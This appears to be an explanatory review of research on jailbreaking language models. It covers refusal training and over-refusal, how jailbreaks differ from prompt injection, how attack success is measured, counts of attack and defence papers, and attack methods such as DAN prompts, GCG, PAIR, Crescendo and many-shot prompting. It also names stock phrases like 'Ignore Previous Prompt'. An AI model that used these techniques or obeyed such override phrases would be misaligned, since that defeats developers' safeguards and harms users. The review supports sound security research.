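# Research on jailbreaking AI models: what has been studied and what has been neglected

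## What is a jailbreak, and what does a paper about one contain?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something it was trained not to do or that its developer's usage policy forbids. The target is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Typically, someone rewords a request that the model would normally refuse, or surrounds it with other text, and sometimes the model answers. This seldom requires breaking into a computer system. Since late 2022, researchers have written hundreds of papers on how to jailbreak models, how to prevent it and how to measure the success of attacks and defenses.

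The word "jailbreak" probably comes from the "jail", a walled-off part of a Unix system, and it became common when iPhone owners began removing Apple's restrictions from their phones. People applied it to chat models almost immediately. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods that users had found by the end of that day. The word carries over an assumption from phones, that the person breaking the restrictions is the product's own user and the opponent is the vendor.

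### How developers train a model to refuse

A model fresh from its first training, on a very large body of text, has no dependable habit of declining anything. Developers add the habit afterwards. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the basic recipe: collect harmful queries, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the pairs. Developers mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers into one dataset D, and training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

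$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here x is a request, y is the answer the developer wants, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. In the formula, a refusal is just another answer to imitate, and a model needs surprisingly few examples to learn refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments from 2023, gives the rule of thumb that if about 5% of the training mix consists of refusal pairs, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

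Large developers do more than this. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists, among other methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer, and constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the comparing, using written principles. All of these methods teach the model to refuse requests through examples and rewards, and the model has no separate list of banned topics to check.

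In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety-trained models can still be jailbroken. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would conflict strongly with the first two goals. The second is "mismatched generalisation". The initial training covers far more kinds of input than the safety training does, so the model can handle some inputs competently without ever having been shown a refusal for them.

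Wei and colleagues then built new attacks from each idea and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. The attacks got forbidden answers to over 96% of the test requests, including all 32 adapted from the two developers' own safety testing. This is decent evidence that those models had both weaknesses, though it doesn't rule out others. The models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still bases its experiments on Wei and colleagues' explanation.

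Other researchers have looked for the weakness inside the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traces much of it to the start of an answer, because refusal training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. A model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when it was made more likely to open with a refusal. If an answer starts some other way, little stops the model from going on to comply with a harmful request. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) hypothesizes that because training teaches the model to give nearly the same reply to a huge range of harmful requests, that reply is easy to learn and easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite.

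Better training might fix this, but nobody seems to have found a method that does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. It looked for refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability and responds to small corrections. No method met all three criteria. The models were small, with eight or nine billion parameters. Outsiders can only do this kind of work on models whose internals are public, so applying the result to the largest commercial systems takes some extrapolation.

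Refusal training can also make a model decline harmless requests, an error called over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trace it to innocent phrases that happen to occur in the harmful training examples and come to trigger a refusal by themselves. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI that involves both errors. They asked the company's o3 model the same technical question about igniting fireworks material in two wordings. It fully answered the neutral version and refused the slightly more sinister one, although both asked for the same figures.

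For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore moved the training target from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h·s. An unsafe answer (s = 0) gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can get a substantial one. Yuan and colleagues report that the model behaved more safely on ambiguous requests and about as safely as before on plainly malicious ones. As a result of this change, jailbreak researchers can no longer divide answers cleanly into refusals and non-refusals.

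### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

So far there have been two parties, a user and a model. Agents add a third, the outside people whose text the agent reads. An agent is a model that runs in a loop of planning, calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a browser, a mail account or a code runner. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every step, tool call and message. When an agent opens web pages or reads mail, it takes in text written by people whose aims may differ from those of its developer and user.

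A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone puts in a model's input to override what its developer or user asked for. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) is a "systematisation of knowledge", a survey that organises a security literature and often re-tests parts of it. It divides the input into the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages and tool results. An injection is direct if it is in the user's message and indirect if it is in the data. Both kinds can work because the model receives all its input as a single stream of text and does not reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read.

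In the standard cases, a user who jailbreaks a model defeats its policy to get something for himself, while a third party who hides an instruction in a web page turns the model against its user. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two by who has the authority to instruct the agent. The user in a jailbreak has that authority but asks for the wrong thing, whereas the third party never had it.

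Direct injection is hard to distinguish from jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates them by whether the request could be legitimate in another context. A company's agent should not reveal the company's pricing algorithm to a customer but might properly reveal it to an internal auditor, so a customer who extracts it has performed a direct injection. Extracting help with a biological weapon is a jailbreak because that help is off limits in every context. An agent can therefore be secure against jailbreaks and still be open to direct injection.

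Usage is much looser than this. Willison (2024), a software developer who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. According to *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security, two standard catalogues of security threats classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection: OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS. Damianakis and Psounis hold that neither jailbreaking nor prompt injection is a subset of the other, and they seem right. A forbidden request sent to a model with no developer's instructions doesn't override any instructions, and a trick that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks the shop's rules without bypassing the model's safety training.

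A single attack can combine prompt injection and a jailbreak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps, in which the injection puts the attacker's text in front of the model and the jailbreak then overcomes a boundary that would have stopped the model from acting on it.

Anyone who wants to count the literature has to decide what to do with this overlap. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy, of the model or of the agent, and so brings about something prohibited. An injection that merely diverts an agent from one permitted task to another is out. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, draw the line more generously: for them a jailbreak prompt tries to violate either the model's guardrails (the filters and instructions that constrain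 it) or the ranking of whose instructions come first. Damianakis and Psounis, who collect injections, leave out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks altogether. Applied to four simple cases, the definitions come out like this:

| Case | Mia and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden text out of a bare chat model | jailbreak | jailbreak | outside their scope |
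| A user gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor | outside their scope | jailbreak | injection |
| A web page gets an agent to do something its safety policy forbids | jailbreak | jailbreak | injection |
| A web page diverts an agent to another permitted task | outside their scope | jailbreak | injection |

The size of the jailbreak literature depends on how broadly a survey defines a jailbreak. The share that concerns agents depends on the definition even more, because injection is a natural way to attack a system that reads web pages and mail. A narrow definition therefore makes the field look more focused on chat than a broad one does. Published totals also count different things. Mia and colleagues screened 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defences, then dropped duplicates, irrelevant work and injections that failed their test, which left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct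 defences. Hong and colleagues' total of 272 counts papers, including those on benchmarks and datasets.

The narrow rule suits questions about safety policy, but the word "explicit" makes it depend on what each company has written down. If one company's safety policy forbids its agent from sending customer data abroad and another company has neglected to include that ban, the same attack is a jailbreak at the first company and perhaps not at the second.

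### The parts of a paper

Papers on jailbreaks have much the same structure, whatever definition they use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry and academic consortium, is probably the clearest example because it spells out decisions that other papers leave implicit.

A jailbreak paper needs a set of forbidden requests. Maple and colleagues use 264, in eleven categories of harm from violent crime to privacy. They ran about 12,000 prompts on twelve systems and kept only those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. From these they favoured prompts that most systems handled safely, and people reviewed what remained. For their larger set of 317, Wei and colleagues kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined. Both procedures are defensible, but they affect the rate of harmful answers before any jailbreak is applied.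 Wei and colleagues' selection ensures that this rate is close to zero on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, while Maple and colleagues' selection doesn't guarantee such a low starting rate.

A paper next lists its target models. Maple and colleagues chose eight models by download count, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They left out closed commercial models, partly because the terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

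The threat model describes the attacker, their access to the model, and their goal. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker can also inspect internals such as the parameters and use them to compute an effective input. Maple and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sends one prompt and gets one reply, which excludes long conversations, images, and agents with tools.

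The method is the procedure that turns a plain request into an attack. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation by Xu and colleagues, describes it as a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt P into a jailbreak prompt T(P). Papers often leave out details of the method on purpose. Wei and colleagues withheld the exact prompts of their strongest attacks, and Maple and colleagues do not disclose which attacks they ran. Withholding these details protects the public but makes independent replication harder.

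A judge then decides whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or, very often, another language model. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge looks at the model's response and the original request P, but never at the transformed request T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. For an agent, the final response may not be enough to judge by, because an agent can plan or do something unsafe and still finish with a harmless message. Mia and colleagues therefore also examine the agent's trajectory.

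The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the judge returns "true". With M for the model, J for the judge and N requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J\big(M(T(P_i)),\,P_i\big)=\text{true}\big]$$

Suppose researchers transform 100 forbidden requests and send each one to a model. If the judge scores 37 of the replies as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 37%. That figure depends on the requests, the transformation, the model and the judge.

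How much an attack achieves depends on how the model behaves without it. If the model already gives harmful answers to 11 of the 100 plain requests, the attack has raised the rate by 26 points, not 37. Maple and colleagues report this difference. Across their eight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. On three of the larger systems the attacks lowered the share, for reasons the researchers leave open.

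The number of attempts can matter more. If the test allowed ten tries per request and counted any success, an attack that works only about 4.5% of the time per try would produce the 37% figure, assuming independent tries and equally hard requests. Reading 37% as the single-try rate would then overstate that rate by a factor of about eight.

The ASR also depends heavily on what the judge counts as a success. Wei and colleagues count any reply that addresses the forbidden request, without checking its accuracy or quality. They label replies that miss the point "unclear", such as a bath bomb recipe given in response to a request about a bomb. Mia and colleagues count only replies that give actionable help. If 9 of the 37 replies in the example are on topic but not actionable, the ASR falls to 28% under the stricter standard.

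Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 requests, the 95% interval around 37% runs from roughly 28% to 47%. The model's version, its settings and any helper model that writes the attack prompts can also change the result. Hong and colleagues therefore record each result as a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, and treat the ASR as a property of the whole combination.

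Papers on defences use the same parts and add a defence, either further training of the model or a guardrail around it. They also need a set of harmless requests, because a defence can bring the ASR down to 0% by blocking everything. When Mia and colleagues ran sixteen defences on a standard test set, two of them brought the ASR to 0% on both models but also rejected all 250 harmless prompts.

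## How large is the literature, and how is it split between attack and defence?

Nobody has a complete count of papers on jailbreaking. Researchers have counted related things, such as journal papers on the security of language models, preprints on their limitations, and distinct attack methods, with totals from 116 to 14,648. Together, these counts give a rough estimate of one to three thousand papers that dealt with jailbreaks in some way by spring 2026. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in most of the counts, but the margin varies a lot.

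### Counting papers

For *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of journals and conference proceedings, for English-language papers from 2021 to 2025. A paper had to mention language models, either "security" or "vulnerability", and at least one problem from a list that included jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage. The search returned 475 records, and removing duplicates left 410 papers. None of the papers were from 2021. Their mean age was 0.337 years, so most had come out in the last year of the search.

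410 is probably much too low as a count of jailbreak papers. The two indexes leave out work that exists only on arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and there is a lot of such work in this field. The search also misses papers that use only the terms "safety" or "alignment", as jailbreak papers often do. But the count includes some irrelevant papers too, because the search term "data leakage" brings in research on privacy, and Singh and Gupta did not read through the results to remove them.

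They report that the number of papers grew by 114.07% a year on average, which is slightly more than doubling. The formula they print for this is upside down. It divides the first year's count by the last year's, which would give a growing field a negative growth rate. With $N_0$ papers in the first year and $N_t$ papers $t$ years later, the rate should be

$$g = \left(\frac{N_t}{N_0}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

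Their software presumably used the correct version, since the result is positive, but the number is still odd. A 21-fold rise over four years gives a rate of exactly 114.07%, so the calculation probably ran from 2022 to 2026. The only 2026 papers in the set are a few that the indexes had listed early, so if the calculation included that year, growth up to 2025 was faster than the reported figure. The figure may also be based on very few papers. One paper from 2022 and 21 from 2026 would fit it, in which case a second paper from 2022 would have lowered the rate to 80%.

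Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, covered arXiv as well as major conferences. They collected about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and looked for those that discuss the limitations of large language models. A keyword filter left 64,110. A language model, Llama-3.1-70b, then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed such limitations, and the researchers kept the 14,648 papers that scored at least 3. On a test set of 445 abstracts, the model agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. (Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 for the model and 0.75 between humans.)

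Those 14,648 papers cover every sort of limitation, from poor reasoning to social bias. Kostikova and colleagues used two methods to sort the 12,261 arXiv papers among them by topic. The first gives each paper at most one topic. It put 15.9%, or about 1,950 papers, under security, which includes jailbreaks but also backdoors and a good deal of work on privacy. The second allows several topics per paper and treats privacy separately. It put roughly 9% to 11% under security, or 1,100 to 1,350 papers. Both figures probably miss some work, because the search covered only four arXiv categories and included papers from the cryptography and security category only if they were also listed in one of those four.

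This study is the most useful one for separating growth in security research from growth in language model research generally. Among arXiv papers on language models, the share that dealt with security rose by 163% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. But papers on all kinds of limitations were also multiplying. Among limitation papers alone, security's share rose only from about 9% to 11% over the whole period. That rise is statistically significant, but a similar one in the conference papers is not. Most of the growth in security research up to March 2025, when the data end, therefore seems to have come from a general boom in research on language models' limitations.

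*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks, comes closest to a count of arXiv papers that reaches 2026. They used 932 arXiv papers from a public database of attacks on language models, maintained by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing such models. Three of the papers date from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026. They accessed the database on 10 April 2026, so the 305 papers cover little more than three months, or about three a day.

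Some of that hundredfold rise may come from how Promptfoo built the database, since someone who starts collecting late will find new papers more easily than old ones. The database is also far from complete. Iyer and colleagues compared it with the reference list of a survey on agent security. The survey cited 26 arXiv papers that belonged in the database, which had only eight of them. If the database holds the same 31% of all such papers, there were about 3,000 by April 2026. With a sample of only 26, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 1,900 to 5,600, and one survey's references are hardly a random sample.

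Of the 932 papers, 712 mention at least one jailbreaking technique and 192 mention at least one form of prompt injection, with some mentioning both. The gap is partly because Iyer and colleagues count only instructions that arrive through outside data as prompt injection, and count some ways of abusing an agent's tools as jailbreaking. The totals may also include papers on other subjects that name a jailbreak only in passing.

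The guess of one to three thousand papers combines these two arXiv counts. It is rough, but the true number is unlikely to be anywhere near 14,648. Iyer and colleagues write that papers on the security of language models now number more than 10,000, citing Kostikova and colleagues, but they seem to have misread a total that covers all limitations of language models. The 272 papers in the survey by Hong and colleagues are probably only a modest fraction of the literature.

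### Keywords and citations

Singh and Gupta also tracked authors' keywords over time and found that "jailbreak" is one of the strongest recent trends in their set. They then mapped research themes by how strongly each connects to the rest of the field and how developed it is internally. Prompt injection scored low on both, which puts it in the quadrant such maps label "emerging or declining".

The map is probably weak evidence on whether researchers are losing interest in prompt injection. Its label for the topic covers both growing and declining themes, and Singh and Gupta themselves think the topic is growing. Later in the paper they call it a "motor theme", but that is the name for the opposite corner of the map, where their results place network security, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. In a separate network of keywords, prompt injection has strong links to "large language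 model", the most central term.

The 410 papers average 4.1 citations each, or about 1,680 in total, and four papers account for 700 of these. *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, has the most citations, with 313, followed by a 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection by Greshake and colleagues, with 187. Low averages are normal for papers this recent, but a very large number of recent papers appear to build on a handful from 2023.

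### Counting attacks

Counts of attacks differ even more than counts of papers. Mia and colleagues list 116 attacks, while Iyer and colleagues have 1,350 in their jailbreaking category alone.

Mia and colleagues searched six sources, including Google Scholar, arXiv and the main computing libraries, for work from 2022 to August 2026. They also followed citations backwards and forwards from influential papers, then screened everything by hand. Iyer and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every attack that works on a deployed model from the 932 papers. It returned 6,366 mentions. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 groups, including the 1,350. In a spot check, Gemini found 76 of 85 attacks and made none up, so the extraction itself seems fairly reliable.

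Merging the names was harder because one attack can have many names. GCG, the best-known automated attack, searches for a string of text that, added to a request, makes a model comply. It appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers, and AutoDAN, another automated attack, has 11 names. Iyer and colleagues accept a claim to novelty for 1,133 of their 2,521 groups, which they call an upper bound because they can't detect a false claim that no other paper contradicts.

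There may be no correct count of jailbreak attacks, because standards differ on whether a known attack with one step changed and a new name is a new attack or a variant. We therefore learn little about how many different weaknesses models have from a statement that researchers have discovered "over a thousand" jailbreaks.

### More papers on attack than on defence

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the split between attack and defence. It covers all of AI security, including image classifiers, speech recognition and privacy, and most of the papers it examines are unrelated to jailbreaks.

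Zhang hand-labelled the papers cited by 16 SoKs, most of them from leading security conferences. A paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defence if it was to prevent, detect or limit such exploitation, or to guarantee that it would fail. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks and papers that were not mainly about either attack or defence. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In Zhang's table, 12 of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defences, although the text says 11.

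The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which SoKs are in the sample. One SoK, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. It covers certified robustness, which means mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't change a model's output. All 16 lists together, with duplicates left in, give a ratio of 1.40 to 1. This falls to 1.10 without the SoK on black-box attacks and rises to 1.92 without the one on certified robustness. There are more attack papers in either case, but 1.24 is only a rough estimate for the field.

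Zhang also counted attack and defence papers in a second group of surveys and reports a mean ratio of 2.15 to 1. This mean is probably too high because it leaves out a survey on making models forget particular training data, which has 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers but no ratio in Zhang's table. The mean covers only 15 surveys, although the text mentions 21 and the table lists 24.

Averaging the ratios is a bigger problem because it inflates the result. If one survey has five attacks for every defence and another has five defences for every attack, they should cancel out, but the mean of 5 and 0.2 is 2.6. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys instead gives 1.68 attack papers for every defence paper, and including the sixteenth survey lowers this to 1.45.

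Only a few of the works Zhang counted concern language models. One is an SoK on membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It cites 43 attack papers and eight defence papers, but it concerns privacy, not jailbreaking. Five others are closer to the subject: an SoK by Wang and colleagues on guardrails against jailbreaks, and surveys by Yi and colleagues (2024), Dong and colleagues (2025), Knowlton and colleagues (2026) and Hakim and colleagues (2026). The table below gives Zhang's figures for these five alongside those from Mia and colleagues.

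| Work | Attack | Defence | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (guardrails) | 35 | 58 | 0.60 |
| Knowlton and colleagues | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Yi and colleagues | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Mia and colleagues, after screening | 116 | 63 | 1.84 |
| Dong and colleagues | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Mia and colleagues, before screening | 271 | 88 | 3.08 |
| Hakim and colleagues | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

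Wang and colleagues wrote about guardrails, so they naturally cite many defences. The difference between Knowlton and colleagues and Hakim and colleagues is harder to explain. Both surveys came out in 2026 with titles indicating that they cover attacks and defences, yet one cites slightly more defences than attacks, and the other cites five times as many attacks as defences. The split evidently depends a good deal on which papers a survey includes.

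Screening by Mia and colleagues also changed their ratio of attacks to defences. They ended up with 43 attacks for every 100 attack candidates and 72 defences for every 100 defence candidates, possibly because their search terms for tools and memory included "poisoning" and "injection". These are names of attacks, so attack papers had more ways to match the initial search.

Pooling the five works that Zhang counted gives 191 attack papers and 144 defence papers, or 1.33 to 1, though some papers are counted more than once. The screened list of Mia and colleagues gives 1.84 to 1. The best estimate for jailbreaks seems to be between four attack papers for every three defence papers and two for every one, though all these numbers come from researchers' own selections. The database behind the count by Iyer and colleagues can't be used to estimate this ratio because it was designed to collect attacks.

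### Why might attacks outnumber defences?

Much of Zhang's explanation is that the two kinds of paper have to prove different claims. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to hold against many attacks, including ones designed to get around it, and on several models, without making them much slower or less useful. This fits what is known about jailbreak defences, some of which stop every attack only by also rejecting every harmless prompt. A defence paper has to rule out that failure, while attack papers have no comparable requirement.

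Zhang also thinks that attackers can produce novel work more easily than defenders, because each new model or interface gives researchers something else to break, and one previously unknown failure can be enough for a paper. Zhang's example is the surge of papers on membership inference after the release of the GPT models. According to the SoK on that topic, many of these papers had weak evaluations.

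Attack papers are also easier to present. Their story can be simple, with a trusted system turning out to be unsafe, and they keep some of their prestige after the developer has fixed the problem because readers think they revealed something basic about how models work. A defence paper can lose its main claim as soon as someone publishes a successful attack on the defence. Defences can also conflict. According to a 2024 SoK (systematization of knowledge) paper, a method that protects a model against one threat may expose it to another, so researchers proposing a defence have more to check.

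Attack research can also require fewer resources than defence research. In Zhang's hardware example, researchers can extract a neural network from a chip with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, while protecting the chip may require a redesign. Similarly, an academic with a normal account can try to jailbreak a commercial chat model, but only the developer can retrain it.

Companies may use defences that they never publish. An SoK on extracting models from phones and other devices reports no known industry defences against several threats, and Zhang takes this as a sign of how little of companies' practice reaches the literature. If that is right, the counts make real systems look less protected than they are.

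These explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. The best evidence is the difference between publication venues. In Zhang's 16 SoKs, papers from security venues include 189 attacks and 90 defences (2.10 to 1), while papers from AI venues include 332 attacks and 297 defences (1.12 to 1). Attacks outnumber defences at all four main security conferences, from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. At the large general AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, defences slightly outnumber attacks. So the nature of AI security doesn't by itself determine the balance, and the habits of reviewers in different communities may well matter.

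But the conferences also differ in subject. Computer vision counts as AI in Zhang's scheme, and its conferences are the most one-sided, with ratios of 4.64 at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV. Zhang attributes this to the long tradition of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A topic with many known attacks and few lasting defences would produce the same ratios even if reviewers were impartial.

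If reviewers favoured attacks, we would expect more defences among the papers that never reached a major venue. Subtracting papers at security and AI venues from Zhang's totals leaves 123 attacks and 131 defences in preprints and other outlets, which is consistent with that idea. Acceptance rates for attack and defence submissions would be a much better test, but Zhang doesn't have them.

### Is the imbalance a problem?

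According to Zhang, the field aims to make AI secure but gives researchers too little reason to work on defence. Zhang doesn't argue that the two sides should be equal or that people should write fewer attack papers. The paper discusses two objections to Zhang's claim.

According to the first, the field may need more attack research at its present stage. Researchers can't defend a system well until they know how it fails, and defences built too early may be weak or give a false sense of safety. Zhang takes this view seriously and adds that attack research sometimes corrects exaggerated fears. For example, one SoK on recovering private data from shared training updates found that some threats were weaker than earlier papers had claimed.

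Zhang replies that several areas, including adversarial examples and membership inference, are years past that early stage. If attacks dominated only because a field was young, the gap between attack and defence papers should have closed as the field matured. In the 16 SoKs, the gap opened around 2016, widened from 2017 to 2022 and was largest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before SoKs include new papers. Zhang accepts a weaker version of the objection, that some subfields may still need mostly attack research while others now need better defences.

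We can learn little about jailbreaks from this history, because nearly all of the widening happened before ChatGPT came out. The evidence is also mixed on whether jailbreak research is still at the discovery stage. Iyer and colleagues estimate that new attacks made up 26.9% of the attacks reported in the second half of 2023, and that this share has since settled at around 18%. Singh and Gupta complain that people often rediscover or extend earlier jailbreaks. Both points suggest that a typical new attack paper now adds less than it did in 2023. However, the 18% figure seems to be a share of all mentions, and papers routinely mention old attacks for comparison. The share of new attacks could therefore fall even if researchers kept finding important new attacks at the same pace.

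The second objection is that defences exist but are hard to use. They may slow a system down, cost too much or require changes to hardware and working routines, in which case more papers on defence won't help. Zhang concedes much of this and ends up asking for more "defensive capacity", broadly defined to include engineering, maintaining benchmarks and ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang still wants more public research, because outsiders can't test or build on a defence that exists only inside one company.

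This second objection seems the stronger one for jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues list 63 defences, which is a fair number, but we can't tell from a count of papers how many of them protect a system that people use. Zhang doesn't settle which incentives would help.

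## How have the methods and targets under study changed since 2022?

Jailbreak research began with prompts that users wrote by hand and shared online. During 2023 researchers automated the search for such prompts, and they have since extended the work to long inputs, multi-turn conversations, images, reasoning models and agents. Research on the older methods and targets has mostly continued. Comparative tests have changed much less. Researchers keep using the same few attacks from 2023 in these tests, often on models that are a year or two old, and they rarely include multi-turn conversations.

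### Hand-written prompts

The first papers slightly predate ChatGPT. In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro attacked GPT-3. A 2024 survey, *Securing Large Language Models*, lists their aims as goal hijacking (getting the model to drop its task for another) and prompt leaking (getting it to reveal its developer's instructions). Both would now count as prompt injection.

After ChatGPT came out, users invented most of the jailbreaks. The Washington Post had covered their best-known prompt, "Do Anything Now", by February 2023, and people could vote for their favourites on the website jailbreakchat. These prompts typically asked the model to play a character or pretend that its rules didn't apply. Researchers mostly studied prompts that users had already found. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reported that most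 jailbreak studies up to October 2023 measured how well existing prompts worked on different models, and only a few generated new ones automatically.

The explanation that Wei and colleagues published in July 2023 let researchers predict weaknesses as well as collect them. Mismatched generalisation, for example, implied that encoding a request, or translating it into a language with little training data, might get past the refusal. Yong and colleagues reported that year that translation worked on GPT-4, and researchers have steadily studied attacks that disguise a request ever since.

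Researchers outside the AI developers had few defences to offer at this point. Developers used safety training and could also run a classifier over inputs and outputs. Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed "self-reminders", which are instructions to behave responsibly, added to the user's message.

### Automated search

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues started the next line of research with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, GCG, uses the internals of an open model to find strings of text that jailbreak it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a review since extended to 2026, that one string could work for many different requests. They also report that strings found on open models worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose internals the researchers couldn't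 see. If strings generally transferred between models in this way, anyone could use a free model to prepare attacks on a commercial one.

GCG's strings look like gibberish, so in 2023 two groups proposed filters that reject text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. AutoDAN, from the same year, evades such filters by using a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's average ASR from 57% to 9% but left AutoDAN's at 70%.

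AutoDAN and several similar methods start their search from human-written prompts, so much of the automated work still builds on the prompts shared in 2022 and 2023. This reuse has made the newer attacks easier to detect.

Another group of defences relies on the fragility of attack text. SmoothLLM randomly alters the input several times to see whether the model's behaviour is stable, and Erase-and-Check removes tokens and checks what remains. This repetition takes a lot of computation. When Mia and colleagues added SmoothLLM to an agent running on a small model, its response time rose more than elevenfold.

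### Models on both sides

Also in 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes a jailbreak prompt and revises it based on the target's response. PAIR needs no access to the target's internals and, according to Peng and colleagues, often succeeds in fewer than 20 queries. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, explores several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones. Other researchers fine-tuned a model specifically to write attacks. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) already treats the use of models as attackers as a distinct branch of the field.

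Defenders did the same. In 2023, Meta's researchers published Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta released two successors in 2024, together with Prompt-Guard, a much smaller classifier for detecting attack prompts. Developers can add such a guardrail to a finished product without changing the model it protects. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), the survey by Yi and colleagues, notes that a defence built for one attack sometimes stops others. But an output classifier checks only the finished text, and an agent may already have acted by then.

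### Longer inputs, new kinds of input, and agents

As models began to accept longer inputs, researchers found that they could fill a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The target model then tends to comply too, and more examples make this more likely. This attack extends a 2023 method that used only a few examples.

Multi-turn attacks spread the harmful request over a conversation. In Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues (2024), the attacker starts with a harmless prompt and escalates by referring back to the model's own replies. Other attacks split a request into parts that each look harmless on their own.

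Research on jailbreaks that use images and audio grew once models could process them. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use altered pictures or emotional speech, sometimes combined with text. Safety training on text may not carry over to these inputs, a mismatch much like the one Wei and colleagues described.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gave attackers another target. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, for instance, weakens refusal by first getting the model to reason at length about something harmless. Peng and colleagues describe 2025 and 2026 as a shift towards attacks on reasoning and attacks carried out by autonomous agents. This is a reviewer's judgement rather than a count of papers by year, but the recent methods that Mia and colleagues list are consistent with it.

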